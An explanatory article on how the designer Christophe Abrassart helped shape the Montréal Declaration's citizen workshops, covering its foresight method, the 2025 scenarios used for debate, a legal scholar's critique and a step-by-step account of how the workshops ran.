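# Christophe Abrassart and the design of the Montréal Declaration's public workshops

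## Who Abrassart is and what he did for the Declaration

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a statement of ten ethical principles for AI. A team led from the Université de Montréal published it in December 2018, after a year of consultation in which more than 500 people took part. Christophe Abrassart, a professor at the university's School of Design, co-directed the consultation with Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the same university.

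The Declaration's writers had three aims: to set out an ethical framework, to guide the move to digital technology so that everyone benefits, and to open a national and international discussion. They address it to anyone who wants to help develop AI responsibly, and to elected and appointed officials. It isn't a law, but they hold that lawyers and politicians can translate its principles into legal and political terms.

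### From the forum to the ten principles

The project began with a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which the university and Québec's public research funds held at Montréal's convention centre on 2 and 3 November 2017. *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the methodology part of the final report, says that the university's organising committee proposed using the event to launch a declaration that the public would help to write. The forum closed with a preliminary version built on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility.

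The team distinguished values, such as well-being and autonomy, from principles for acting on them. Under the first principles, people should increase the well-being of sentient beings and respect the autonomy of moral beings. The drafters deliberately kept these principles simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete them.

Experts had already produced statements of this kind. Earlier in 2017, a three-day conference at Asilomar had led to 23 principles for AI research, which more than 1,200 researchers signed. The Montréal team added a long public stage between the draft and the final text. In this stage, which they called co-construction, citizens, experts and interested organisations would debate the draft and propose measures of their own.

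From February to October 2018 the team ran about fifteen workshops. Some were citizen cafés, three-hour sessions open to anyone and usually held in a public library. Others were co-construction days, which brought together citizens, experts and interested organisations for a full day in Montréal, Québec City and, on 9 October, Paris. In both formats, small groups read a short story about AI in the near future and argued about it. Most of the workshops took place in the winter, and the main round was over by the end of April.

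The text that came out in December, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), has these ten principles:

1. Well-being
2. Respect for autonomy
3. Protection of privacy and intimacy
4. Solidarity
5. Democratic participation
6. Equity
7. Diversity inclusion
8. Prudence
9. Responsibility
10. Sustainable development

The order of the principles implies no ranking. Each principle has one general sentence followed by numbered requirements. There are 62 requirements in all, ranging from four under sustainable development to ten under democratic participation. Five of the draft's values kept their own principles. Justice and knowledge are no longer headings, and the team added five new principles after analysing the workshops.

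### A designer with a background in ecodesign and foresight

Before he taught design, Abrassart earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Université Paris 1 and a doctorate in management sciences from Mines ParisTech, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Christophe Abrassart*, a profile on an academic directory site. He then spent more than ten years in research, management, auditing and consulting, working on corporate social responsibility, foresight and ecodesign (designing products and services to do less environmental damage). He joined the School of Design as an assistant professor in late 2011 and became an associate professor in June 2018, in the middle of the consultation.

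Those dates come from a single profile, but the posts themselves are better supported because the Declaration's own credits match them. The credits list Abrassart as an associate professor in the School of Design, co-director of the Lab Ville Prospective (an urban foresight laboratory in the Faculty of Planning) and a member of the Centre de recherche en éthique (an ethics research centre). Dilhac chaired that centre's ethics and politics group, so the two co-directors shared a research centre as well as a university.

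The laboratory matters because the consultation took its overall shape from strategic foresight, the structured exploration of several possible futures to choose what to do now. Dilhac and Abrassart's diagram of the method carries the laboratory's name. Abrassart continued to use foresight after the consultation, mostly on environmental questions. In *La prospective stratégique pour imaginer les transitions socio-écologiques*, a talk to a Québec conference on sustainable communities, Abrassart (2022) asked how towns could close the gap between their climate intentions and the emission cuts they need, and do so fairly.

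### The library workshops of 2014

The best evidence of what Abrassart could bring to a public consultation is a pair of workshops unrelated to AI. *Towards impact design for public services* (Gauthier, Proulx and colleagues, 2020) reports that Montréal's public libraries had fallen behind those of other Canadian cities in opening hours, books per resident and number of branches. The city had a programme of thirteen library projects to catch up, and in autumn 2013 its library directorate asked a research group at the School of Design for help. The group was to work on several of the new libraries and, while doing so, develop a general model that the city could reuse.

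The group's answer was codesign, which means designing with the people affected. In *Le design social*, Abrassart, Gauthier and colleagues (2015) describe three stages. First, the designers study the neighbourhood through interviews, observation and expert documents. Then they bring together a deliberately mixed group of librarians, residents, architects and local organisations. Short talks give everyone basic shared knowledge, and teams develop rough ideas that the facilitators have prepared. Each team presents its result in a form anyone can follow, such as a sketch, a short play or the front page of a local newspaper set some years in the future. In the last stage, everyone discusses what the exercise has taught them about the library. The group was clear that the purpose was to come up with services nobody had listed beforehand, not to make decisions.

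Abrassart and his colleague Sébastien Proulx prepared and ran two such days with the rest of the research group. The first took place on 18 April 2014 in Pierrefonds, a borough where a well-off residential district is across from more modest housing, where many immigrant families live. Architects had already won the competition for the new library. About thirty people met to work out how games could make the building more inviting and perhaps bring the two populations together a little.

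Five teams each received a filmed portrait of a real resident, whom they had to look after for the day. One team's resident was an avid reader of modest means who was very inventive at finding new titles. The facilitators offered the team a sample game, a mystery about a librarian's lost glove and umbrella, with clues hidden around the shelves. The team instead invented a "discovery generator", which would lead a reader from one prize-winning book to related authors, films and records and project the trail on the wall of the entrance hall. In the afternoon, the filmed residents could join the debate in person.

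The second day, on 6 June in Villeray, had a more open agenda because it came before the architecture competition. The facilitators wrote three starting fictions: a rooftop garden that lent out tools and seeds, a café with shared workspaces, and a platform for exchanging amateur know-how. They gave each fiction to two teams so that the teams would disagree in front of everyone else. The results took the form of a front page of *L'Écho de Villeray* dated 6 June 2018, four years ahead.

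This work rests on a theory that combines abduction and mediation. Abduction is the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for inventing a hypothesis that would make sense of a puzzling result. Designers do something similar when they start from an outcome they want and invent both an object and the way it would work. Mediation means that an imaginary object can connect people who had no reason to deal with each other, in ways that nobody could have deduced at the start. For example, the projected reading trails suggested a community of local readers that did not yet exist. Abrassart and colleagues think abduction and mediation reinforce each other, and that this is what makes such design "social".

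They also worried about staging a sham of democracy. A workshop can fail because nothing participants say affects the building, or because professional designers talk over residents, who know the place intimately but aren't used to arguing about it in general terms. Their remedies included preparing the citizens, meeting on site, choosing the right moment in the project, and getting the experts to think like ordinary library users for a while.

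Much of this reappeared in the Declaration's workshops, which also opened with a facilitator's fiction and ended with a newspaper front page from the future. Many of them took place in public libraries, and Dilhac and Abrassart cite the 2015 article where they justify that choice. According to a footnote in the article, the sociologist Michel Callon and his co-authors wrote about public controversies as a way of learning but never quite proposed inventing new ones. The Montréal team's work in 2018 can fairly be described as inventing controversies about AI.

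Abrassart was not the sole inventor of the format. Proulx ran both library days with him, and the group had studied earlier library projects in Vancouver and France. A third author of the article, Marie D. Martel, worked for the city's culture department at the time. She is almost certainly the library science professor Marie Martel named in the Declaration's credits.

No one had measured the method's effects very well. The claim that the Pierrefonds day changed what the future library would be comes from the people who organised the day. Gauthier, Proulx and Martel later acknowledged the difficulty in a paper that Abrassart did not co-author. Persistent questions about the value of its work had led the research team to study its impact, with a federal grant obtained in 2017. One of the main lessons was that designers need to get much better at evaluation.

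### Who did what

The credits do not list Abrassart among the ten members of the forum's scientific committee or the nine people who wrote the preliminary version, so there is no ground for crediting him with the choice of the seven values. Dilhac was involved from the start. He, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Christine Tappolet are on both lists, but of the three only Dilhac went on to direct the co-construction. Abrassart's documented role begins at that next stage, when he shared the title "scientific co-director of the co-construction" with Dilhac.

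Abrassart is credited as one of the eighteen writers of the final Declaration. Nine of them had written the preliminary version, and he is one of the nine newcomers. His name comes first because the list is alphabetical. He is the only one of the eighteen from a school of design; most of the others work in computer science, philosophy or law.

The credits list each person's post but not what each person wrote, and expertise is a poor guide to who wrote what. For example, the Declaration's glossary explains the "rebound effect", in which more efficient equipment leads people to use so much more of it that the total burden on the environment grows. An ecodesign specialist would know that idea well, but so might several other people on the list.

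### Who wrote the report

The Declaration came with a long report, and here the credits are more helpful. The university's repository entry for Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino (2018), in *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence*, has those three as authors of the whole. Nathalie Voarino was the team's scientific coordinator and a doctoral candidate in bioethics. The French edition, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), opens with the Declaration itself and continues in six parts:

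- Part 1, the approach and the method
- Part 2, a survey of international recommendations on AI ethics
- Part 3, the results of the winter workshops
- Part 4, the activities of autumn 2018
- Part 5, the online consultation and the written submissions
- Part 6, the priority areas and their recommendations

Dilhac and Abrassart alone wrote Part 1, which covers the project's origins, the case for consulting the public, the workshop formats and two worked examples of a group's discussion. It is Abrassart's clearest written contribution and the main account of how the consultation worked, so anyone judging the method depends heavily on the two people who directed it. They are not neutral, though they are fairly open about the objections they met, including the suspicion that the whole thing was a rather vain academic exercise.

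Voarino, Abrassart and Camille Vézy, a doctoral candidate in communication, wrote Part 4, *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018). They report on the Paris day, where 26 people discussed democracy, the environment and work at three tables, the team's term for its small discussion groups. They also cover a discussion with a coalition of cultural organisations and an exercise in which graduate students drafted policy briefs from the citizens' concerns.

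Part 6, which makes recommendations on algorithmic governance, digital literacy, the digital inclusion of diversity, and ecological sustainability, is harder to attribute. The repository entry doesn't establish that Abrassart wrote the ecological chapter, though his career might suggest it, because the entry lists three names for several hundred pages. Similar content doesn't settle the question either. A passage in Part 6 on libraries as places of inclusion closely resembles the 2015 article, but Martel is as plausible a source for it as Abrassart. Dilhac and Abrassart describe the recommendations as the work of committees of researchers and professionals who developed the workshops' proposals. Recommendations in any chapter that doesn't carry Abrassart's name are therefore best credited to the team.

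## Using foresight and writing the 2025 scenarios

A value such as "autonomy" is hard to debate for three hours without a case to argue about, so the team wrote cases set a few years in the future. Dilhac called this a "prospective methodology applied to ethics" in testimony to a parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca.

### From 2025 back to 2018

The Lab Ville Prospective's diagram, which Dilhac and Abrassart reproduce, has three steps:

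1. Explore: participants read a story about 2025 and work out which ethical issues AI could raise in that sector.
2. Reason back: they decide what Québec should do in 2018–2020 to reach a future that people would actually want. The French term is *rétrospection*; the usual English one is backcasting.
3. Act: people try the measures out and put them into use.

The third step is the vaguest. It has a question mark on the diagram, and workshop participants only got as far as imagining the launch of a measure.

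Someone who backcasts starts from an imagined future and looks for the decisions that would lead towards or away from it, whereas a forecaster starts from the present and estimates where it is heading. In the 2022 talk on sustainable communities, Abrassart contrasted foresight with weather forecasts, live traffic apps, projections of economic trends and science fiction. On this view, the future results from what people do together, so it isn't predetermined.

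One of the talk's examples was low-carbon travel in Québec in 2030. Experts already know to estimate the share of electric cars, but somebody has to think of a network of fast cycle paths for long-distance electric bikes before experts can estimate how many people will use it. Abrassart uses foresight largely to come up with ideas like this network.

The team chose 2025 because it was close and fell in the middle of the decade in which they expected AI to spread intensively through society. That expectation was a good forecast, although the scenarios themselves were not forecasts. The seven-year horizon was short for the laboratory. The other projects on Abrassart's list looked ten to thirty years ahead. One of them, a later project for the City of Montréal, used twelve workshops on scenarios for 2050, followed by backcasting, to contribute ideas to the city's new planning and mobility plan.

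### Why stories and not a survey

The team wanted participants to give reasons, hear other people's and arrive at recommendations. Dilhac and Abrassart therefore did not want to ask poll questions such as "Are you afraid that AI will replace judges?" They accept that polls are useful to officials and social scientists, but a poll collects the opinions people already have.

They also drew on two French writers. Georges Amar, a specialist in foresight and transport, thinks people prefer something familiar that doesn't work to something promising but unfamiliar. For him, the job of foresight is therefore to provide words and concepts for the unknown, so that people can think about it and act on it even while it stays unknown. The historian Michel de Certeau described the future as confronting the present with something other than itself. Abrassart used both quotations again on slides in 2022.

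A reader who spends ten minutes reading a fictional scenario set in 2025 may stop treating today's arrangements as the only possible ones. Abrassart calls this loosening of fixed ideas "cognitive defixation". An everyday example from the talk is the *trottibus*, a "bus" made up of children walking to school together, which shows that a bus doesn't have to be a vehicle.

Groups that deliberate tend to drift towards extremes, so participants who begin by distrusting AI may end up hating it. Dilhac and Abrassart thought a facilitator could do only so much about this, and they proposed writing unexpected events into the scenarios to redirect the discussion.

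The scenarios did not need to come true. The interim report of June 2018 (Déclaration de Montréal, 2018) described the method as anticipating controversies over emerging technologies, or over situations in which people push the use of these technologies to the limit of what anyone can anticipate, whereas a forecaster would normally stay well within that limit.

### Paradigm bias

The team also worried about what it called "paradigm bias", in which an established way of posing a problem can determine which questions people ask about it, often without their noticing. It gave the example of driverless cars. Discussions of their ethics often start from the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards a smaller number. On Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that applies the dilemma to cars, visitors choose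 whom the car should spare.

The question is reasonable, but someone who asks only that will never get to who owns the street or whether poorer districts get worse routes. Transport designers have their own bias, which the team called the "speed-distance" paradigm, in which travel is a matter of covering ground quickly. For the alternative, in which travel is also an experience and a way of connecting people, Abrassart's slides refer to Amar's 2011 book *Homo Mobilis*.

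The team's own driverless-car story keeps part of the trolley dilemma, since owners can switch their cars between "altruistic" and "selfish" settings, but it sets the dilemma within a conflict over public space.

Facilitators were also to look out for "orphan" issues, which matched none of the draft's principles and so were a reason to propose an addition to the Declaration. This is a sensible precaution, because displaying seven values on a poster also influences which issues participants raise.

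Even with this precaution, in nearly all the scenarios somebody has already installed the AI, and the characters have to cope with it. Some members of the public asked whether writing principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. Dilhac and Abrassart thought this a fair question, but answered that criticism alone would neither stop the technology nor change its course. That may be true, but it is also an assumption about the future that is built into the scenarios.

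### How to build a scenario

Each scenario combined four ingredients:

- a problem in one sector, such as how a judge decides under uncertainty
- the experience of a user in 2025
- a system that learns from data, with one or more named AI techniques
- ethical and social issues, such as privacy or the fair sharing of gains

The third ingredient, the unusual one, required the writers to specify what kind of machine they had in mind, which ruled out the generic threatening machines of films. It also gave the experts at a table something definite to explain.

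Nine people wrote the scenarios: Abrassart, Valentine Crosset, Dilhac, Martin Gibert, Vincent Mai, Christophe Mondin, Nathalie Voarino, Camille Vézy and Alessia Zarzani. Crosset was a doctoral candidate in criminology, Mai was doing a doctorate in robotics, and Gibert advised a Montréal AI institute on ethics. The report doesn't identify who wrote which scenario, so it is unclear which ones were Abrassart's.

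Participants debated eighteen scenarios between February and May 2018. The summary table has nineteen entries because the carbon-based social score appears under two themes:

| Theme | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Predictive health | Digital twins; an insurer that wants a customer to change his lifestyle; a home robot that reports on an 80-year-old to her family; a doctor and an algorithm that differ on a diagnosis |
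| Smart city | Two on driverless cars; a fridge that nudges a family to eat better; a social score based on a family's carbon footprint; a smart toy of doubtful loyalty |
| Predictive education | AlterEgo, a classroom assistant; AlterEgo2, which steers pupils towards careers; Nao, which helps a lecturer prepare and update a talk |
| Predictive policing and justice | A preventive arrest; a judge who departs from an algorithm's recommendation |
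| Work | Software that polices the "good atmosphere" of an office; the carbon score again; compulsory video interviews scored by AI; a company restructuring; robots' representatives on a training committee |

The report prints five of the stories in full, one per theme. Two of them show well what the recipe could do.

### Olivier and his 126 twins

On 10 March 2025, Olivier learns from his phone that one of his 126 digital twins has been diagnosed with depression. A digital twin here is a real person whose biology and health profile are similar to his.

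In the story, Health Canada has collected Olivier's health data, including his step counts and hours of sleep, since December 2023. It has also bought his public social media posts from Alphabet and Baidu. It combines all this with his medical history and genetic predispositions, then compares the result with everyone else's data in a "global health cloud" run by the World Health Organization.

The technique is clustering, a form of unsupervised learning. Without predefined groups, the system sorts people so that those in the same group resemble each other more than they resemble people in other groups.

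Health Canada's algorithm recommends that Olivier go to a mental health centre for preventive treatment, work less than 40 hours a week and exercise more. He ignores it, because he is in the middle of a contract that could make his career. Over the next few months, 25 of his twins receive a similar diagnosis.

The official example of an ethical issue for this story is data confidentiality, but the numbers are at least as interesting. One twin in 126 is less than 1%, which is very weak evidence about Olivier. A reader can't tell whether twenty-five, about 20%, is unusually high, because the story doesn't give the rate among people in general. And clustering can find people who resemble Olivier without showing that the resemblance has anything to do with depression.

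The story works rather well as a prompt, though it would be useless as a prediction because that rate is missing. It leaves participants to argue about how much evidence should justify telling a healthy man to cut his hours, and whether his employer or insurer should be told.

### Sylvia's sentence

The second story's title refers to parole (*libération conditionnelle*), but the story is about sentencing. In autumn 2025, Sylvia, who is 29, learns that Jean, her partner of ten years, has cheated on her. In revenge, she hacks his connected fridge, which sends his shopping list to a store and normally takes his severe peanut allergy into account. After the hack it no longer does, and Jean is hospitalized after eating a ready meal with a trace of peanut.

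At Sylvia's sentencing, an algorithm calculates an 80% chance that she will reoffend within two years and assigns her two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It uses fixed facts about her past, namely her age at her first offence and her record, which includes hacking her mother's pill dispenser at 18 and the neighbourhood's security cameras at 25. It also uses factors that can change, such as her job, the company she keeps, her relationships and the remorse she expresses, and compares her with many similar cases.

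The system uses supervised learning: developers give it past cases with known outcomes, and it learns which characteristics are associated with reoffending. If its estimates are accurate on average, an 80% risk means that about eight in ten people with profiles like Sylvia's reoffended.

The judge can follow the recommendation or put Sylvia on probation, on condition that she enters a new rehabilitation programme. The programme has no track record, so the algorithm cannot take it into account. The judge, who likes social innovation, chooses probation. Sylvia will have two and a half years of regular supervision, and she must find a legal job and use her hacking skills in cybersecurity.

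This construction is clever because it depends on a real limit of the technique. A system trained on past cases can estimate how similar people fared under the old options, but it has no data on an option nobody has tried. If judges always followed the system, no new programme would ever build up the record it needed.

Readers never learn who decided how to turn a prediction, an 80% risk of reoffending, into a punishment, two years in prison. They also don't learn whether Sylvia reoffended, so workshop participants had to judge the decision without hindsight, which also suits a debate better than a forecast.

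### Raso's objection

Jennifer Raso (2024), a law professor at McGill University, thinks that looking to the future is the problem. She argues in *Responsible AI* that initiatives like the Declaration separate the future effects of AI from its present and past ones. Even the phrase "development of AI" implies that the systems have yet to arrive. If development is in the near future, then use and harm come later still, and responsibility can be put off. But governments already use algorithms that hurt people, and new systems learn from the data that the old ones produced, including its biases. She suspects that the consultation contributed to this focus on the future, because it seems to have dealt with hypothetical problems rather than existing tools for border security, facial recognition or risk assessment.

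Some of what Raso says about the process is wrong or overstated. She refers to two years of consultations, but the process took thirteen months from the forum to the final text. She also says that there is no easily available information on who took part, but Dilhac and Abrassart print the names of about 220 participants who agreed to appear, fewer than half of the total. She asks what kinds of dialogue took place, and Dilhac and Abrassart follow two tables from the first sticky notes to the final proposal. The Montreal Declaration's *Co-construction* page lists the topics participants heard about beforehand in the co-directors' opening talk: what AI is, which ethical issues it raises and what the organisers expected of citizens.

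Raso finds experts in media studies and in science and technology studies "notably absent" from the team. This criticism is only partly fair, because the scenario writers included doctoral candidates in communication and criminology, and the workshop method borrowed the idea of a "hybrid forum" of experts and laypeople from Michel Callon, a sociologist of science whom Raso herself cites. She also mentions race studies and disability studies, and nothing in the credits contradicts her about those fields.

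Her question about dissent is harder to answer. Participants could object, and Dilhac and Abrassart report that several attacked the belief that technology can organise society rationally. But the closing exercise was to announce an initiative for the "responsible deployment" of AI. A table could presumably have announced a ban, though the instructions did little to encourage one.

Dilhac and Abrassart did know this history. They trace decision algorithms back to the 1950s, citing examples such as sorting emergency patients and predicting heart attacks, and say that the old questions about who decides and who answers for errors have come back. Two of the scenarios, the preventive arrest and Sylvia's sentence, are about pre-emption and risk assessment, which are both on Raso's own list.

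But Sylvia's story supports her point. The algorithm compares Sylvia with past offenders, and the scenario doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the police and courts had treated those people fairly. Sylvia's own record consists of three ingenious hacks. Making the defendant someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood would have raised the problem of biased data at once.

The second step of the method is the best reply to Raso. After imagining 2025, participants had to propose measures for 2018–2020, which in the spring of 2018 meant more or less immediately, so it's hard to say they were putting off responsibility. But this only answers the objection about timing. Backcasting produces present measures against imagined harms, and participants discussed harms that people were already suffering only if somebody at the table raised them. The team could have fixed this easily by adding a few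 real cases to the eighteen invented ones.

### When 2025 arrived

Olivier's notification remains fictional, since Health Canada doesn't match citizens with digital twins and the World Health Organization doesn't run a global health cloud. But the concern behind the scenario is still relevant. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023) contacted nearly 150 organisations that had signed the Declaration and interviewed about ten. One concern raised was that false positives in preventive medicine could make patients anxious, which is almost exactly Olivier's situation.

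Sylvia's story put the algorithm in a courtroom. Raso's Canadian examples for 2024 are federal and less dramatic. One is the concern that immigration authorities use facial recognition to undermine refugees' claims, and another is software that assesses visa applications in batches. By then the federal government also had a directive on automated decisions, and its departments were slowly completing impact assessments. None of the eighteen scenarios takes place at a border, a tax office or a benefits office.

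In its interim report of June 2018, the team admitted that the scenarios had barely touched on the environment, democracy, propaganda and the media, or security, and promised to take these up in the autumn. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable describes one of the three new stories for the Paris day, set in 2022, shortly before a presidential election. A video of the outgoing president making compromising remarks about immigrant workers has gone viral. His spokesman says a foreign agency faked it with generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them. The video is banned but keeps circulating on foreign sites.

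These additions were well chosen. The *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025), from the Québec research observatory Obvia, has sections on health, education, work and law, much like the winter 2018 scenarios, but also on democracy, arts and media, and the ecological transition.

The scenarios' biggest omission was the general-purpose chatbot. Dilhac and Abrassart did discuss chatbots in 2018, including a shop assistant called Inès and a medical adviser called Melody. They wrote, reasonably at the time, that well-trained chatbots did as well as humans in very narrow conversations but could not pass for human in broader ones. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could talk about almost anything, and by 2023 the signatories Bretel interviewed were bringing up generative AI's invented answers and breaches of confidentiality.

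The method for writing the scenarios may have made general-purpose chatbots harder to foresee. In the stories printed in full, each system has one job, and the named techniques sort people into groups, learn from labelled cases or learn by trial and reward. Nao, the lecturer's assistant, is used most like a present-day chatbot. Pupils chat with AlterEgo and ask who its favourite singer is, but none of them asks it to write their homework.

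Failing to anticipate chatbots would be close to disqualifying in a forecast of 2025. It is a smaller failure in scenarios meant as prompts, but it still matters. General measures such as digital literacy training carry over to chatbots easily, but specific ones are harder to transfer because workshop participants designed them for the machines they had just read about.

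## Running a workshop, with two tables followed step by step

Dilhac and Abrassart answer two traditional objections to consulting the public on a subject like AI. One is that ordinary people don't know enough about the technology, the law or politics to discuss it usefully. The other is that demagogues can use popular prejudice to win support for unreasonable or even tyrannical proposals. Dilhac and Abrassart reply that everyone, including experts, has biases, but that a group can overcome much of this bias under four conditions.

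### The four conditions

1. The participants should differ in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin. A uniform group is likely to miss whatever its members have never had to think about.
2. They need relevant and reliable information before they start. People who know nothing about a subject can amplify each other's mistakes.
3. Somebody or something has to moderate. Otherwise people tend to accept only what fits their existing beliefs (confirmation bias), and the group can drift towards an extreme.
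4. The organisers should repeat the exercise with many small groups. Nobody can meet the first three conditions with a huge crowd, and a single small group leaves almost everyone out.

The team only partly met the first condition. Men and women came in nearly equal numbers, but a large majority of participants had some post-secondary education.

Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran looser two-hour cafés outside the libraries. At the Maison d'Haïti on 25 April 2018, secondary-school pupils and retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood discussed the story about the smart fridge. They talked about cooking as something people do for each other, with a "touch of love" in it. No other type of consultation had brought up this idea from the same story. This suggests that inviting different people mattered, though the looser format may also have helped.

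### What Condorcet's theorem can and can't do here

The case for many small groups draws on the marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. His jury theorem is about a group that votes on a question with one right answer. Suppose there are *n* voters, an odd number, and each has the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum of

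C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*.

Bigger groups do better if *p* is above one half and worse if it is below. With *p* = 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, rising to about 73% in a group of nine and 98% in a group of 101. With *p* = 0.4, the figures are about 35%, 27% and 2%.

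This is a problem for anyone who wants to put AI policy to a very large group, because nobody can ensure that its members are right more often than not. Dilhac and Abrassart's solution is to let people talk. A well-run discussion should raise each person's competence and so meet the first requirement, that *p* be above one half. They admit that discussion breaks the second requirement, independence, because people who talk to each other influence each other. Condorcet feared such influence because it leaves room for manipulation. Since a discussion group can't grow very large, Dilhac and Abrassart add more groups.

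It's a reasonable trade, but the percentages above no longer apply, because eight people who talk until they agree are closer to one independent vote than to eight. Separate tables are more independent of each other, but they had much the same introduction and often read the same story, so they could easily make the same mistake.

The larger difficulty is that Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. Dilhac and Abrassart themselves say that public ethics involves favouring some legitimate interests over others, and they give the example of a medical application that would cure more people by using their data without consent. A case like that has no correct verdict for a majority to find. The theorem gives the team a decent reason to listen to many groups, but very little reason to think that what the groups agree on is true.

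### Experts, lay people and libraries

The team borrowed the term "hybrid forum" from a 2001 book by Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe. In a hybrid forum, experts and lay people work through a controversy together while neither group knows how it will turn out. Lay people contribute their knowledge as well as their votes. Dilhac told the parliamentary committee, in the testimony on openparliament.ca, that the aim was to benefit from the "field expertise" of citizens and stakeholders.

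Specialists in computing, health or law were supposed to answer factual questions, such as how an algorithm learns to make a diagnosis. The ethicists' job was to look after the conditions for a good discussion, clarify the issues, and tell participants which arguments were faulty and why. This last task gives an ethicist a lot of power over someone who isn't used to arguing with philosophers.

Dilhac and Abrassart saw that experts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about a technology they know well, and that they are often overconfident, especially when they predict where their own field is going. Experts therefore took part as citizens, which was meant to reduce both their biases and their authority over the rest of the table.

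The decision to hold the cafés in libraries followed from changes that Abrassart had already worked on. Besides lending books, Québec's libraries were starting to offer digital training, discussion space, tools to borrow and small workshops for making things. Dilhac and Abrassart expected them to have a key role in introducing AI responsibly. The libraries' local recruiting also did more to bring in the general public than social media or the partners' websites.

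The full days took place in more prominent venues, the Société des arts technologiques (a digital arts centre in Montréal) and the Musée de la civilisation in Québec City. The calendar in the Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists the Québec City day on 6 April 2018 and a café at a library in the city the next day.

### The two timetables

Dilhac and Abrassart print a typical schedule for each format:

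| Stage | Citizen café | Co-construction day |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and welcome | 13:00–13:30 | 8:30–9:00 |
| Introduction to AI, its ethical issues and the scenarios | 13:30–14:00 | 9:00–10:00 |
| Tables discuss issues in 2025 | One hour from 14:00 | 10:00–11:30 |
| Plenary on the issues | None | 11:30–12:30 |
| Lunch | None | 12:30–13:30 |
| Tables turn to what Québec should do | Until 16:00, ending with the front page | 13:30–14:45 |
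| Plenary on the tables' work | 16:00–16:30 | 15:00–16:00 |
| Closing remarks | None | 16:00–16:30 |

A café had three or four tables, each with a facilitator and six to ten people. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, which lists Abrassart as leader of the citizen deliberation, gives the group size as five to eight people.

On the full day, the tables had two hours and 45 minutes to themselves, only 45 minutes more than at a café. Most of the day's extra time went to plenaries, which took two hours instead of thirty minutes.

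At each table, participants first wrote ethical issues individually on sticky notes, then grouped the notes under the draft's principles. They discussed the notes, voted with coloured dots and put two or three priority issues on a poster. Then they proposed measures for 2018–2020. Finally, they wrote the headline and first paragraph of an imaginary 2020 newspaper article announcing that one of their ideas had started. Writing alone at the start takes little time and is a valuable safeguard, because people's opinions are independent for those few minutes.

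The team adapted this format from the "world café", in which people move between tables at regular intervals while a host stays behind and summarises the last conversation for the newcomers. In the Montréal version, everybody stayed at one table so the discussion could go deeper. The team also added the introduction, the scenario, the poster and a participant's booklet, which contained the draft's principles, a glossary and a list of types of recommendation with examples.

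Because participants stayed at one table, a group whose discussion started badly had to wait for the plenary to hear anything different. In a world café, new people would have joined it every so often.

Anyone who wants to repeat the exercise can also use *Penser l'intelligence artificielle responsable*, a later guide by the team at Algora Lab. Its purpose is similar to that of the reusable facilitation kit Dilhac and Abrassart had planned to publish. It is for teachers, community representatives, officials and citizens who want to run their own discussions of AI. It covers the second condition thoroughly, with plain explanations of algorithms and machine learning, and lists possible measures, from laws and audits to training and codes of conduct.

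### Eight citizens and a driverless car

The first of the two tables that Dilhac and Abrassart follow met at a public library in Montréal. Its eight members were interested in new technology, and they walked and cycled with their families.

Their story takes place in autumn 2025, in a pilot zone covering two Montréal boroughs. Driverless cars travel at 25 km/h there, but at rush hour they may reach 50 on a few main roads, behind barriers that keep pedestrians out. Samia, a massage therapist, likes the arrangement because the slow traffic is safe for her cat and the cars have an "altruistic" setting, which protects the greatest number of people even if that harms the passenger.

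A group of cyclists is angry that the barriers have taken over public space. In protest, they throw themselves in front of the cars, knowing that the altruistic setting will save them. But Samia's husband Robin, a computer specialist, has, out of love, secretly switched her car to "selfish". When a protester named Laurène crosses the barrier, the car doesn't react as she expects and injures her badly. The technicians at the traffic centre had also failed to slow it from 50 to 10 km/h.

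Participants used the sticky notes to raise concerns well beyond the accident. They asked whether people would become too dependent on the cars, whether there would be any room left for spontaneous trips, whether working-class districts would get the same road layout as wealthy ones, and whether someone could trace everybody's journeys or hack a whole fleet. None of the draft's seven values covered the last question, so the participants proposed security as an additional principle.

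After almost 45 minutes of discussion, the dots converged on three issues:

- Security: a centralised system keeps traffic flowing but is easy to attack.
- Justice: the settings could vary by social class, with one kind of route for poor districts and another for VIPs.
- Well-being and autonomy: people could lose spontaneity and freedom of movement, and the system would know where they were.

Dilhac and Abrassart call this selection original because debates about driverless cars usually concern security, responsibility and privacy. They are partly right. It isn't surprising that justice came up, because the writers' own example of an ethical issue for this story was fair sharing of public space. But the table came up with settings that depend on class and, surprisingly, left responsibility out of its top three, even though Robin, Laurène and the technicians could all be blamed in the story.

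The participants at this table then proposed six measures, and Dilhac and Abrassart print three of them. One was training in "collective vigilance", modelled on a driving licence. Another was a committee of different interests that would deal democratically with accidents and injustices, and the participants insisted that it have the power to decide. The third was an evaluation of the city's urban plan during the transition.

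The front-page headline of 13 March 2020 announces the first "literacy workshop" in autonomous mobility. (The newspaper is the *Gazette de l'IA responsable* in the Déclaration de Montréal's interim report and the *Journal* in the final one.) Québec's public libraries have set up a training programme on driverless vehicles that includes test rides and covers vigilance, a code of conduct, the rules, sharing the street with bicycles and trucks, the algorithm's settings and how to join the city's decision-making committee.

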